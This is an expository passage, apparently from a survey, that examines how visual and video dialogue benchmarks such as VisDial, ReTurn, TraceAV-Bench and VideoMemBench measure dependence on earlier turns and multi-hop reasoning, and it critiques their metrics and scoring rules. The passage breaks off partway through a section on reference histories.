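Das and colleagues counted pronouns to show that VisDial is more than a set of separate questions. They found at least one pronoun in 38% of its questions, compared with 9% of those in VQA, and in 19% of its answers and 98% of its dialogues. They took this as confirmation that a system must work out what pronouns refer to in order to do well. Alamri and colleagues' figure of 55.2% for AVSD comes from a similar count.

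Counting pronouns overstates how often questions depend on earlier turns, because many pronouns refer to nothing mentioned before. In *History for Visual Dialog*, Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) found that questions like "Is it sunny?" are among the most common in VisDial. The 98% figure is even weaker evidence of dependence, since it includes any dialogue with a single pronoun in its ten questions and ten answers. Counting pronouns also misses some dependent questions, such as "What about the other?", because standard software does not tag "other" as a pronoun. Agarwal and colleagues had to add it by hand.

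The hard case is a pronoun with only one possible referent. In the imagined clip of the man and his fern, "Is he wearing a coat?" can only be about the man, so a system can answer the question from the video, and the question is not context-dependent. Kim, Tan and Bansal (2020) use the same rule in *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*. If a question mentions "he" and the only person in the picture is a boy, they count it as answerable from the image.

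A question with several possible referents may still be answerable without the earlier turns. If there are two men and both wear hats, "Is he wearing a hat?" has the same answer whichever man the speaker means. One referent may also be much more likely than the others. Someone who asks "What colour is it?" about a photograph of a dog on a sofa probably means the dog. So a question depends on the earlier turns only if its plausible referents lead to different answers, and people can disagree about which referents are plausible. Video makes this harder to judge because new referents can appear partway through, such as a second man walking in.

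### What people can answer without the history

Agarwal and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a VisDial image and one question about it, without the earlier conversation or the caption. The workers chose a statement describing whether they could answer the question, but did not answer it. The instructions used a photograph with a dog and a boat as an example. A person would need the earlier conversation to answer "What is its color?", because "its" could refer to either, but could answer "How old is the dog?" by common sense or guessing.

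Three workers judged each of 1,035 questions, and the researchers kept the 885 on which at least two agreed.

| What the workers chose | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Can confidently answer from the image | 594 | 67.1% |
| Need to know what came up before | 97 | 11.0% |
| Can infer the answer by common sense | 94 | 10.6% |
| Can only guess | 59 | 6.7% |
| Can't tell | 34 | 3.8% |
| Question not relevant to the image | 7 | 0.8% |

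The 11% is far below the 38% of questions that contain a pronoun, but it is quite uncertain. The 150 discarded questions probably include many borderline cases. If all of them needed the history, the share would be 24% of the original 1,035, and if none did, it would be 9%. Workers can also be confident but wrong. One might feel sure about "Is he smiling?" without realising that the conversation was about a different man, although the instructions warned against such assumptions.

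Kim and colleagues had two annotators judge all ten questions on each of 100 images. Both annotators marked 81% of the questions as answerable from the image alone, and their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The other 19% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how many questions need the history, because it includes questions that only one annotator marked as answerable from the image.

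Agarwal and colleagues' 67% and Kim and colleagues' 81% are closer than they appear, because only Agarwal and colleagues had a separate category for common sense. Adding that category to their 67% gives 78%.

In a smaller check, Kim and colleagues found that only 2 of 200 questions could be answered from the history alone. Das and colleagues had expected this, since people rarely ask for something they have just learned. A model can still use earlier answers to make a better guess, even when they do not settle the question.

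#### Showing annotators the correct answer

Kim and colleagues also showed their annotators the correct answer so that they could check whether it followed from the question and the image. This changes what the study measures, because the answer can clarify an ambiguous question. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog and a white boat, and the question is "What colour is it?" Without the answer, an annotator cannot tell which one the question is about. An annotator who sees the answer "brown" knows it is about the dog, and may conclude that the image was enough.

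Seeing the answer can also correct an annotator who wrongly thought a question was answerable. An annotator who was sure that "he" meant the man in front will notice if the answer fits only the man behind him. The net effect on the 81% is uncertain, though hindsight probably makes more questions look answerable than really are.

A more direct method is to compare the accuracy of a group that answers with the history and a group that answers without it, as the VisDial ranking study did in 2016. When people could see the image, the history raised their recall at 1 by only two points, which fits the low estimates of how many questions need the history.

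### What the history adds to a model's score

Agarwal and colleagues trained several versions of a network that had won a 2019 competition in answering single questions about images. They tested them on the full VisDial validation set and on VisDialConv, the 97 dialogues containing the questions that workers said needed the history. The table gives NDCG from 0 to 100. The versions that use both image and history differ in where they combine the two.

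| Input | NDCG, full set | Recall at 1, full set | NDCG, VisDialConv | Recall at 1, VisDialConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, history | 51.67 | 45.21% | not reported | not reported |
| Question, image | 59.94 | 45.95% | 52.07 | 41.65% |
| All, history joined at the end | 60.27 | 51.12% | 53.01 | 47.63% |
| All, history combined with the question first | 60.17 | 50.99% | 53.81 | 48.35% |
| All, history combined with the image first | 62.44 | 47.50% | 55.48 | 44.54% |

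Recall on VisDialConv seems to cover mostly ordinary questions, although Agarwal and colleagues present the scores as results on the 97 selected questions. A recall score of 41.65% is impossible on 97 questions, because 40 correct answers give 41.24% and 41 give 42.27%. It matches 404 correct answers out of 970, the number of questions in 97 full dialogues. NDCG does measure the selected questions, because only one question per dialogue has the relevance judgements it requires.

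On the selected questions, the history raised NDCG by between 0.9 and 3.4 points, depending on the version. After further training on relevance judgements, the best version gained 4.3 points. These gains are statistically significant, according to Agarwal and colleagues, but small for questions that people said they could not answer without the history. This may be partly because NDCG rewards safe answers. On at least 13% of the selected questions, one model's top answer was noncommittal, such as "I cannot tell".

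#### Why recall rose and NDCG barely moved

When the network received the history at the end, NDCG on the full set rose by only 0.33 points, but recall at 1 rose by 5.17. Unlike NDCG, recall at 1 counts only the exact answer that one person typed as correct. Both scores should rise if the history mainly supplied missing facts, but only recall would rise much if it mainly helped the model choose between "yes" and "yes, he is".

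The gain in recall also seems too large to come mainly from the history supplying missing facts. If about 11% of all questions need the history and the model improved only on those, its recall on them would have to rise by 47 points to produce the overall gain of 5.17. On the selected questions, the same model's NDCG rose by less than one point. So most of the gain in recall must come from questions that people can answer without the history.

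Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of earlier turns. All their models with history also received the caption.

| Earlier turns available | NDCG | Recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no caption | 61.04 | 47.18% |
| One | 59.29 | 49.07% |
| Five | 58.24 | 50.61% |
| All | 57.81 | 50.87% |

The researchers suggest that a model with more history memorises keywords and patterns in it, which helps it find the exact answer but makes it worse at recognising other good ones. In one example, the model answers a question about whether there are spectators with "No, only 3 persons playing and 1 watching", apparently because an earlier answer contains the phrase "other 3 persons". When the researchers randomly removed up to three earlier turns during training, NDCG rose from 57.81 to 58.97 and recall at 1 stayed at 50.87%. This supports their view that the model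 had relied too much on the history.

However, NDCG is an imperfect measure of correctness because the relevance judgements behind it are noisy. Training on these judgements raised the NDCG of Agarwal and colleagues' main model from 60.27 to 72.22 but cut its recall at 1 from 51.12% to 26.94%. The two scores reward quite different behaviour, so a change in only one is weak evidence about whether a model understands the conversation.

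### Does the history reveal the answerer's style?

One person wrote all the answers in each VisDial dialogue. Someone who has replied "yes, it is" three times will probably do so again, so a model could use the earlier answers to predict the wording of the next one. The human participants in Das and colleagues' study used the history this way.

In *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*, Qi, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that the top-ranked answers from all the baseline models they examined tended to be about as long as the earlier answers in the same dialogue. They argue that the history should help a model interpret the question but should not directly influence its choice of answer. When they removed the direct connection between history and answer, the average length of the top answers moved closer to that of the answers annotators considered relevant.

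They also report NDCG gains of about 15 to 16 points for four older models, but they combined removing the connection with a second change that can involve training on relevance judgements. Agarwal and colleagues gained almost 12 points from such training, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of the history.

Agarwal and colleagues' results also fit the style explanation. With the history but no image, their model had a recall at 1 of 45.21%, almost the same as the 45.95% it reached with the image but no history. Its NDCG was more than 8 points lower with the history than with the image. The history was thus about as useful as the image for finding the exact words someone typed, but much less useful for finding acceptable answers.

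Style probably doesn't explain the whole gain from history, because the history also contains facts and the caption. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the caption from their best model's input, NDCG fell from 72.2 to 71.6 and MRR from 42.3 to 40.7. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the earlier answers in one style while keeping their facts. If recall at 1 then fell nearly to the level of the model without history, style would account for most of the gain.

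Qi and colleagues point out that the annotators who judged relevance could also see the history. They may have preferred answers that suited the conversation, such as "Yes, he is" over plain "Yes". This should have helped models that use the history on NDCG as well, which makes their tiny gain more striking.

### How many earlier turns help on AVSD

Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of earlier turns available to their AVSD system. On the DSTC7 test, CIDEr was 1.182 with no earlier turns and 1.305 with one. More turns made almost no difference, with the best score, 1.308, at three turns and 1.294 at nine.

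The most recent turn would be enough if follow-up questions usually referred to the turn just before them. But the system also had the video, caption and summary in every run, and the summary could supply facts from turns it did not receive. The experiment therefore shows that older turns added little when the system already had the caption and summary, and they could help more without those descriptions.

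Style could also explain the gain from one turn, since matching words raise the CIDEr score. It could likewise explain the 12.8-point increase in recall at 1 that Alamri and colleagues got by adding the history to the question.

### Dependence and the cost of conversation

The opposite mistake is to conclude that questions depend on earlier turns because models do worse in conversation. Two effects are easy to confuse here. Let the complete question be a version that includes everything the earlier turns supplied, such as "Where does he leave the watering can?" in place of "Where does he leave it?" Then

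dependence = accuracy(complete question, video) − accuracy(original question, video)

and

conversational cost = accuracy(complete question, video) − accuracy(original question, video, history).

If the watering can is the only object the man puts down, the question does not depend on the earlier turns. A model might still do worse in conversation, for instance because it wrongly mentioned an umbrella two turns earlier and sticks to that. Measuring dependence requires removing the earlier turns, as VideoMemBench's designers did in their necessity check. Two studies from late 2026 mainly measure how much worse models do in conversation.

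#### The same clues, all at once or one per turn

Besides hiding frames, Suresh and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when the clues arrive one per turn. They tested 18 models on 10,023 questions about 6,822 videos, with two to seven clues per question. Some of the videos, from a collection called CLEVRER, show simulated objects colliding, and the others show real people and objects. As a control, the researchers presented the clues in one bulleted list. The clues came in the same order in both conditions, and all the frames stayed visible.

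On average, the models kept 97.0% of their single-paragraph accuracy when the clues came in a list and 75.2% when they came one per turn. Splitting the text into separate clues therefore had only a small effect by itself. Every model did worse with one clue per turn than with the list, by amounts ranging from 6.3 percentage points of single-paragraph accuracy for o3 to 42.0 for InternVL3.5-8B.

The loss cannot come from a missing clue, since the models had received the same information by the last turn. An unlucky order of clues was not the cause either, since the loss remained in two models tested with three different orders. Answers that hit the length limit were also not the cause, since excluding those questions only changed the average loss from 21.8 to 21.9 points.

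The researchers then edited recorded conversations for a subset of 3,218 questions and had the models answer the last turn again. The table shows results for three of the six models.

| Conversation before the final answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clue per turn, model's replies kept | 44.6% | 35.1% | 48.2% |
| Replies deleted | 50.8% | 45.1% | 53.8% |
| Each reply replaced with "Noted." | 47.1% | 42.5% | 55.1% |
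| Replies kept, full request repeated at the end | 46.2% | 46.8% | 50.4% |
| Filler turns, then the full request | 53.1% | 48.5% | 56.0% |
| Replies replaced with a wrong answer | 15.7% | 17.6% | 46.0% |

Deleting the replies raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points, so the replies were hurting performance. Models did well after filler turns, which suggests that a long conversation does not lower accuracy by itself. Scattering the clues across turns also hurts, since repeating the full request helped even when the replies were kept. Replacing the replies with "Noted." can lower accuracy, however. Kimi-VL-A3B fell from 20.8% to 7.9% because it often copied the word as its final answer.

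Models often commit to an answer too early. In the seven-turn CLEVRER conversations, 87.2% of first replies named a specific answer, although several answers still fitted the only clue so far. Models changed a wrong answer on the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after repeating it for four or more turns. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference arises because hard questions produce longer runs of errors. The experiment with planted wrong answers is better evidence that an earlier mistake affects later replies.

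The same CLEVRER conversations give rough estimates of both effects. Average accuracy was about 69% with all the clues in one paragraph. It was about 16 points lower (53%) at the end of the conversation and about 29 points lower (40%) after only the first clue. The 29-point gap may overstate the effect of missing the other six clues, because models could decline to answer at the first turn and a forced guess might have scored better. Even so, one clue out of seven was enough for more than half of the single-paragraph accuracy, which is possible because clues that together identify the answer are not always all necessary.

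#### Earlier questions and earlier clips

*When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReTurn, a benchmark of 7,000 tasks in which the final request leaves out something essential. In half of the tasks, the user shows a new clip and asks the model to apply an earlier question to it. In the other half, the user asks a new question about an earlier clip instead of the current one. Half of the tasks rely on visual evidence and half on audio.

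For comparison, the researchers gave each model the complete question and the right clip directly. Across 13 models, median accuracy on open-ended questions was 93.7% with this direct input and 72.3% in conversations with a self-generated history.

The tasks come in matched pairs that share a final question, target clip and correct answer but differ in how strongly the other clip points to a different answer. The table gives median accuracy on open-ended questions in five-turn conversations.

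| Condition | What the model must take from the history | What the other clip suggests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | The question | The same answer | 79.5% |
| Reground | The question | A different answer | 48.5% |
| Retrieve | The clip | No strong competing answer | 78.9% |
| Rebind | The clip | A plausible wrong answer | 19.9% |

Retrieve and Rebind depend on the history in the same way, but their scores differ by 59 points. The difference comes from the competing clip, so a low score in conversation is a poor measure of how much a question needs the earlier turns. Removing the current clip from Rebind raised accuracy by 39.5 points for Qwen3-Omni and 52.9 for MiniCPM-o 4.5, although the models still had to find the answer in the earlier clip. Some of that gain may come from having less input to process.

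Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the competing clip instead of removing it. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy barely changed (52.6% to 51.7%), but the share of its answers matching the replacement clip rose from 0.1% to 36.5%. The model was often answering about the wrong clip, and the swap changed which wrong answer it gave.

They propose that models have two separate difficulties: recovering the earlier question or clip, and connecting the right question to the right clip. Their tests on Reground support the distinction. Qwen3-Omni recalled the earlier question 96.8% of the time when asked, but answered only 81.8% of the tasks correctly. Restating the question raised its accuracy to 95.2%. If forgetting the question explained the errors, the model's recall should have been much worse.

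In the multiple-choice version of Reground, the answer options also appear only in an earlier turn, so a model has to remember which letter stands for which answer. That has little to do with understanding the clips. In a test on 128 of these tasks, restating the options raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy by 41.4 points, while restating the question raised it by 14.8. Readers who see only the original score could easily mistake forgotten options for a failure to understand the conversation.

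During development, Sun and colleagues favoured questions that models could answer directly and that showed a measurable effect of history. This tends to increase ReTurn's overall drop, so the drop is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary conversations. The team also relied on automated checks of the questions and answers and did not measure agreement among people. The matched pairs are more informative than the overall drop because they hold the question, clip and answer fixed.

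Even tasks that need the history can have shortcuts. In Reconfirm, the earlier and current clips have the same answer, so a model can repeat its earlier reply without processing the current clip. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer in Reconfirm does not show that the model used the current clip. In Reground, repeating the earlier reply gives the wrong answer.

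## Counting the reasoning steps a question needs

Some questions need a single fact from the video or an earlier turn, while others need a chain of facts in which each one leads to the next. Benchmark designers measure these chains in hops, where a hop is one reasoning step that finds a piece of evidence or carries a result to the next step. They usually publish the nominal hop count, which is the number of hops they assigned to the question. The effective hop count is the smallest number of hops needed to answer it, and a shortcut can make this much lower than the nominal count.

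### How three hops become one

Suppose a benchmark includes this question about the imagined clip: "Where does the man leave the object he picks up right after pocketing the key?" Its designers intend three hops:

1. Find the moment when he pockets the key.
2. See what he picks up next, which is the red watering can.
3. Follow the can until he puts it on the windowsill.

But the can is the only object he puts down, so a system can ignore the key, look for a man putting something down, and answer correctly in one hop. The options can also give the answer away. If they are a windowsill, a piano, a desk and a bathtub, and the clip shows only the windowsill, the system only has to recognize which one is in the room. If the wrong options are absurd, the system doesn't need the video at all, and the effective hop count is zero.

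A second object would block the first of these shortcuts. If the man also leaves an umbrella by the front door, and "by the front door" is one of the options, a system has to work out which object the question means. The nominal count is three in every version because it counts the steps the designers planned. The effective count also depends on what else is in the clip, the options and what the system already knows.

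This makes the effective count hard to measure. If a system succeeds by a shorter route, the count is no higher than the length of that route, but a shorter route may exist even when no system succeeds by one. What counts as one step is also partly a matter of convention, since "find him pocketing the key and see what he picks up next" could be one hop or two. Hop counts from different benchmarks are therefore not on the same scale.

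### The precedent from text

Researchers met this problem earlier in questions about text. The designers of HotpotQA wrote questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In one version of the task, a system receives those two along with eight irrelevant ones. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it cannot combine them. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 67, comparable to the scores of the best multi-hop models of the time. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs could still answer more than 80% of the questions.

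One of their examples works like the watering can example. The question is about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. A reader is supposed to find the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then look up the bonobo's former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a system can go straight to it.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) designed *MuSiQue* to block such shortcuts. They built each question by joining single-hop questions, and joined two only if the second relied on the answer to the first. The important change was that they tested this link instead of assuming that a question with two clauses needs two steps. They masked the first answer where it appeared in the second question and checked whether a model could still answer it. The resulting dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops, and a single-hop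 model's F1 on it was 30 points lower than on earlier datasets.

### What recent video benchmarks count

*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defines a hop as a single dependent step of reasoning or of updating the evidence. The benchmark has 100 questions about 71 videos, with 26 answer options per question, and its rules exclude questions that could be answered from a single frame. Annotators wrote down how they reached each answer and turned these notes into three to seven milestones per question, 456 in total. A milestone can be finding a moment, reading a sign, counting or doing arithmetic, so several milestones may concern the same few seconds of video.

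The milestones record how a person solved the question, but some steps may not have been necessary. The milestones include 88 checks that rule out alternatives or verify a result, and a system could skip these and still answer correctly. The milestones are more useful for judging how a system reached its answer than for counting the steps a question needs. A language model compares the system's recorded steps with the milestones and gives a separate score for the evidence the system gathered, so a lucky guess earns less credit than a well-supported answer.

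An and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for counting hops. They cite a theorem about models that compose k relations in a single pass, such as finding the employer of the sister of someone's neighbour. Under certain assumptions about how the model directs its attention, it needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d is the width of its internal representation and H is the number of attention heads. For any fixed model, a long enough chain is therefore out of reach.

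But the chains in the benchmark are much shorter than that. For a hypothetical model with 16-bit precision, a width of 4,096, 32 heads and 32 layers, the denominator is about 16.8 million, and the theorem rules out only chains of more than 500 million hops. An and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is not about video questions. It gives no reason to expect difficulty at five hops, though such questions can be hard for other reasons.

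*Agentic Active Omni-Modal Perception for Multi-Hop Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOV-Bench, whose 519 questions combine sights and sounds from different parts of a video. It has 295 two-hop, 138 three-hop and 86 four-hop questions, an average of 2.60 hops. A language model wrote the questions from transcripts and descriptions of events. The researchers removed those that another model could answer from the text alone, then people checked the answers, the wording and the supporting evidence. These checks can catch a question that needs no video, but a question written with four hops would pass even if one hop were enough to answer it.

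### Hiding the evidence for one hop

*TraceAV-Bench* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the hops are needed. Its 2,200 multiple-choice questions cover 578 videos averaging 35 minutes. Each hop is a piece of evidence labelled with its place in the video and whether it is seen, heard or both. A question has 3.68 hops on average, spread over about 15 minutes.

Language models built these chains from minute-by-minute descriptions of the videos. Neighbouring events in a chain had to share a named person or thing, and the chain had to span a minimum stretch of the video. Events linked this way may not all be needed to answer the question. For example, three scenes can feature the same dog when only the last one matters. The researchers therefore had another language model look for questions that only appeared to need several hops, as well as leaked answers and weak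 wrong options. This step removed 1,047 of the 4,360 candidates.

They then tested the finished benchmark by replacing evidence with black frames and silence. The table shows average accuracy for four models. In the hallucination tasks, the model has to reject a false premise, such as a sound that never occurs.

| Input | 12 general tasks | 3 hallucination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 43.84% | 54.46% |
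| One random hop hidden | 28.87% | 28.03% |
| All hops hidden | 22.02% | 20.96% |
| Random guessing | 20.29% | 20.39% |

With all the hops hidden, the models did little better than chance, so the annotated segments seem to contain nearly all the useful evidence. Accuracy would fall further from one hidden hop to all of them even if only one of four segments mattered, because hiding a random segment would remove it a quarter of the time and hiding all four would remove it every time. Feng and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that this further fall would not be expected if a single moment could answer the question.

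The size of the first fall is better evidence. Questions in the general tasks have about 3.6 hops on average. If just one hop per question mattered, hiding one at random should have lowered accuracy only to about 37%, but it fell to 28.87%. More generally, suppose that m of a question's h hops are necessary and that a model without one of them can only guess. Hiding one hop at random should then remove a share m/h of the model's lead over chance. The models lost 15.0 of their 23.6 points, or 64%, which gives

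m ≈ 0.64 × 3.6 ≈ 2.3.

By this rough estimate, a typical question really does need more than one piece of evidence, but fewer than its nominal count.

The estimate could still be too high, because a minute of black frames may make a model answer wrongly even when that minute is irrelevant to the question. Hiding an unrelated minute would control for this, as Suresh and colleagues did with frames in their study of conversation. Hiding each hop in turn, instead of one at random, would also show which questions have unnecessary hops.

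Some of the scores are also puzzling. With one hop hidden, all four models scored exactly 23.79% on locating events in time and exactly 23.89% on counting, and they also tied on both tasks with every hop hidden. Models could tie when all the evidence is hidden because they fall back on the same default option, but this explanation is less convincing when most of the evidence remains, so the exact figures need some caution.

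### Why more hops can be easier

If hop count determined difficulty, accuracy should fall steadily as the count rises. On MOV-Bench it often does not.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 54.92% | 49.28% | 51.16% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 57.29% | 58.70% | 44.19% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Captioner | 52.88% | 54.35% | 53.49% |
| Ming-Lite-Omni-1.5 | 49.83% | 53.62% | 41.86% |
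| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 56.27% | 50.00% | 47.67% |

Xu and colleagues tested eight models directly, and four of them did better on three-hop questions than on two-hop ones. The differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 4 points for the three-hop questions and 5 for the four-hop ones. Signs of a decline are clearer at four hops, where seven of the eight models scored lower than at two.

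Feng and colleagues compared questions with two to four hops against those with five or more. MiniCPM-o 4.5's score fell from 55.3% to 47.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed, from 67.5% to 66.7%. The two groups also contain different mixes of tasks, and scores vary widely by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.8% on following a person or object through changes, which takes 4.19 hops on average, but only 51.5% on giving the minute when something happens, which takes 3.40.

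A clearer case comes from Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossModalQA*, whose 1,863 questions concern encyclopedia articles and images instead of videos. They represent the evidence for each question as a network in which every entity and every image is a point, and each fact or picture is a link. If V is the set of points and a is the answer, the hop count is

h = max d(v, a), over all points v in V,

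where d is the number of links on the shortest path between two points. In other words, it is the distance from the answer to the farthest piece of evidence.

GPT-4o received all the correct articles and images, so it did not have to search for anything. It still did worse on three-hop questions than on two-hop or four-hop ones. Cai and colleagues think this is because the hardest type of question, which requires comparing a set of images, mostly has three hops. GPT-4o answered 29.2% of these exactly right, compared with 77.3% of the questions that identify something from its appearance and then ask for a fact about it.

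The formula helps to explain why image-set questions are harder than their hop count suggests. One question asks which Brassica species have yellow flowers. From a picture of one species, the first link leads to that species, the second to Brassica, and the third to another species in the answer. The distance is three whether the system has to compare four species or forty, because this kind of hop count measures the depth of the reasoning but not how many things the system has to inspect.

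The same study also shows that giving a system evidence early can shorten the chain of reasoning. Some questions require a system to identify an object from facts and then describe its appearance, such as the colour of the cap in a portrait that a certain museum owns. GPT-4o scored 66.6% on these questions when given only the correct images and 64.2% when given the correct images and articles. Cai and colleagues attribute the good result without articles to a shortcut, since a system that receives the right portrait no longer has to work out which portrait the question means. Giving a system only the relevant part of a video could remove a reasoning step in the same way.

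### Links between turns

All these counts concern evidence for a standalone question. In a dialogue, a question can also depend on earlier turns, called its parents. Hu and colleagues describe this dependence in VideoMemBench with three numbers.

- Distance is the number of turns back to the earliest parent. If turn 5 depends on turn 1, the distance is 4.
- The number of parents is how many earlier turns the question directly depends on.
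- Chain depth is the number of links in a sequence of dependent turns. If turn 7 depends on turn 4, turn 4 on turn 3 and turn 3 on turn 1, the depth is 3.

None of these is the number of steps needed to find evidence in the video. "What colour is the object from the first turn?" might have a distance of eight but require looking at only one frame. A question about the turn just before it might require a search through an hour of video.

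Chain depth is especially easy to mistake for reasoning difficulty. A system answering turn 7 does not have to repeat the reasoning of turns 1, 3 and 4, because the answer to turn 4 is already in the history. If that answer is correct, the system only has to link turn 7 to turn 4. A deep chain may therefore require no harder reasoning than a shallow one, but it has more earlier answers that could be wrong and cause later errors.

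### How VideoMemBench builds its dialogues

VideoMemBench has 326 dialogues, one per video, with an average of 7.6 turns and a maximum of 21. Of the 2,476 turns, 1,387 (56%) depend on earlier ones, whereas workers judged that only about 11% of VisDial questions did. A turn and the earlier turn it depends on are one to nine turns apart, and chains of dependent turns are up to seven links long. 348 turns depend directly on two or three earlier turns.

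Each of the 1,794 links is either an episodic link or an answer link. In a video about animal police officers, the first turn (T1) establishes that the suspect in a mugshot is an anteater. A later question asks whether the hippo officers are present in "the scene from T1". This is an episodic link, because the system has to remember which scene the first turn was about but does not need the answer. Another question asks whether an animal that appears later is "the target from T1". This is an answer link, because a system that had wrongly answered "an otter" would look for the wrong animal.

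Three language models build the dialogues before people review them.

1. A planner, GPT-5.5, looks at frames from across the video and decides how the turns will depend on each other before anyone writes a question. More than half the turns must have a parent, and at least one must have two or three. The planned turns must also cover the beginning, middle and end of the video.

2. A generator, Gemini 3.5 Flash, writes one turn at a time. It first finds a visible fact to serve as the answer and then writes a question about it, referring to earlier turns with phrases such as "the player identified in T1".

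3. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, tests each dependent question for necessity by trying to answer it with the video and the rest of the dialogue, but without the parent turns. The pipeline rejects the question if the judge answers correctly with a confidence of at least 0.5. The judge also compares the question with its parents to find leakage, and uses frames from the relevant part of the video to check the answer.

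4. The generator rewrites rejected turns, and after two failures in a row the planner changes that part of the dialogue. The judge finally works out from the wording of each question which earlier turns it needs, and rejects the dialogue if the result differs from the plan.

Eight experts then watched the videos and reviewed every dialogue, correcting or removing faulty turns.

This is much stronger than counting pronouns, and it resembles MuSiQue's test of the links between questions, but the automatic check has three weaknesses. It removes all the parents at once, so for a question with two parents it can show only that at least one is necessary. (The experts did assess each parent separately.) A question also passes if the judge gets it wrong for an unrelated reason, such as tiny lettering on a sign. Finally, the judge is told not to guess what a missing turn contained, whereas a model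 taking the test is free to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that prompt wording affects how well models do when part of the input is missing, so a judge told to find the most likely answer might have rejected more questions.

### Chain crediting

Hu and colleagues score turns with episodic links one at a time. For turns with answer links they use chain crediting, in which a correct answer counts only if every answer it builds on was also correct. Let T be the set of turns with at least one answer link, and let c(t) be 1 if the model answers turn t correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A(t) be all the earlier turns that can be reached from t by following answer links backwards. Then

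score = (1/|T|) × Σ c(t) × Π c(a), summing over t in T and multiplying over a in A(t).

If a model answers turns 1 and 7 correctly but makes a mistake at turn 4, which connects them, it gets no credit for turn 7. This rule stops models from earning credit for a lucky answer when they got an earlier, connecting turn wrong. But it also lowers the score when a model makes ordinary visual mistakes early on, even if it remembers the conversation perfectly.

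The table shows results for people and five of the 25 models, all given the same 128 frames. The last column is the square of the accuracy on all turns.

| Respondent | All turns | Turns with episodic links | Turns with answer links | Square of first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.1% | 86.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 49.1% | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.4% | 46.6% | 30.3% | 25.4% |
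| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 49.0% | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 47.8% | 27.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.8% | 32.1% | 12.3% | 12.1% |

If a model's mistakes were independent of each other and every turn were equally hard, its chain-credited score would be at most the square of its accuracy on all turns. A turn with an answer link has at least one earlier turn that must also be correct, so Claude Opus 5 would earn credit at most 0.523 × 0.523, or about 27%, of the time. Longer chains would lower this further. Accumulated error would therefore put the chain-credited score far below the accuracy on all turns even if the model remembered the whole conversation.

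Claude Opus 5 scored 35.7%, above the prediction, so its mistakes were not independent. If it got the earlier turns in these chains right about as often as other turns, then it answered at least 68% of the dependent questions correctly when all its earlier answers were right (35.7 divided by 52.3). A correct earlier answer may help with the next question, or mistakes may cluster in difficult videos, where small or blurry details make every turn hard. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

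### How much harder are dependent turns?

Hu and colleagues report that five models did 13 to 17 points worse on dependent turns than on independent ones. They scored dependent turns by averaging the episodic score and the chain-credited answer score, and they acknowledge that the stricter rule contributes to the gap. We can calculate how much it contributes, because they give the accuracy on all 2,476 turns and on the 1,089 independent ones, and the accuracy on the remaining 1,387 follows by subtraction. The fourth column below shows the result when each dependent turn counts on its own.

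| Model | Independent turns | Dependent turns, as reported | Dependent turns, each on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 51.4% | 38.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.6% | 37.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 36.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 47.4% | 30.1% | 39.7% |

The gap shrinks from about 13 points to less than 2 for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but stays at 7 or 8 points for the two Qwen models. The two groups of questions also differ in other ways, so the remaining gap doesn't measure memory alone. Still, most of the reported difference comes from the scoring rule, and dependent turns seem only slightly harder than independent ones for the strongest models.

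This also affects the results for distance and number of parents. Averaged over all models, accuracy on dependent turns fell from 30.2% at a distance of one to 23.1% at five or more. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 41.1% to 30.2% over the same range. When the number of parents rose from one to three, accuracy fell from 40.8% to 29.8% for Kimi K3, from 34.9% to 23.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 30.1% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

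Forgetting older turns and difficulty combining several of them may explain only part of these declines. Kimi K3 answered 49.8% of dependent turns correctly, but its scores in the comparison by number of parents are all 40.8% or lower, so that comparison must use chain crediting or a similar rule. The comparison by distance probably does too. Under such a rule, a turn with three parents has more earlier answers that could be wrong, and a turn late in the dialogue can have a longer chain behind it, so some of the decline would appear even in a model that remembered everything.

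Also, only 59 turns have three parents, so a score of about 30% on them has a standard error of 6 points. All three models show the same trend, but they answered the same 59 questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered all three scores. A better comparison would group turns by the number of parents, score each turn on its own, and give every model a reference history.

### What a reference history adds

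Hu and colleagues did replace the models' earlier answers with the correct ones for three models. On turns with answer links, accuracy rose sharply.

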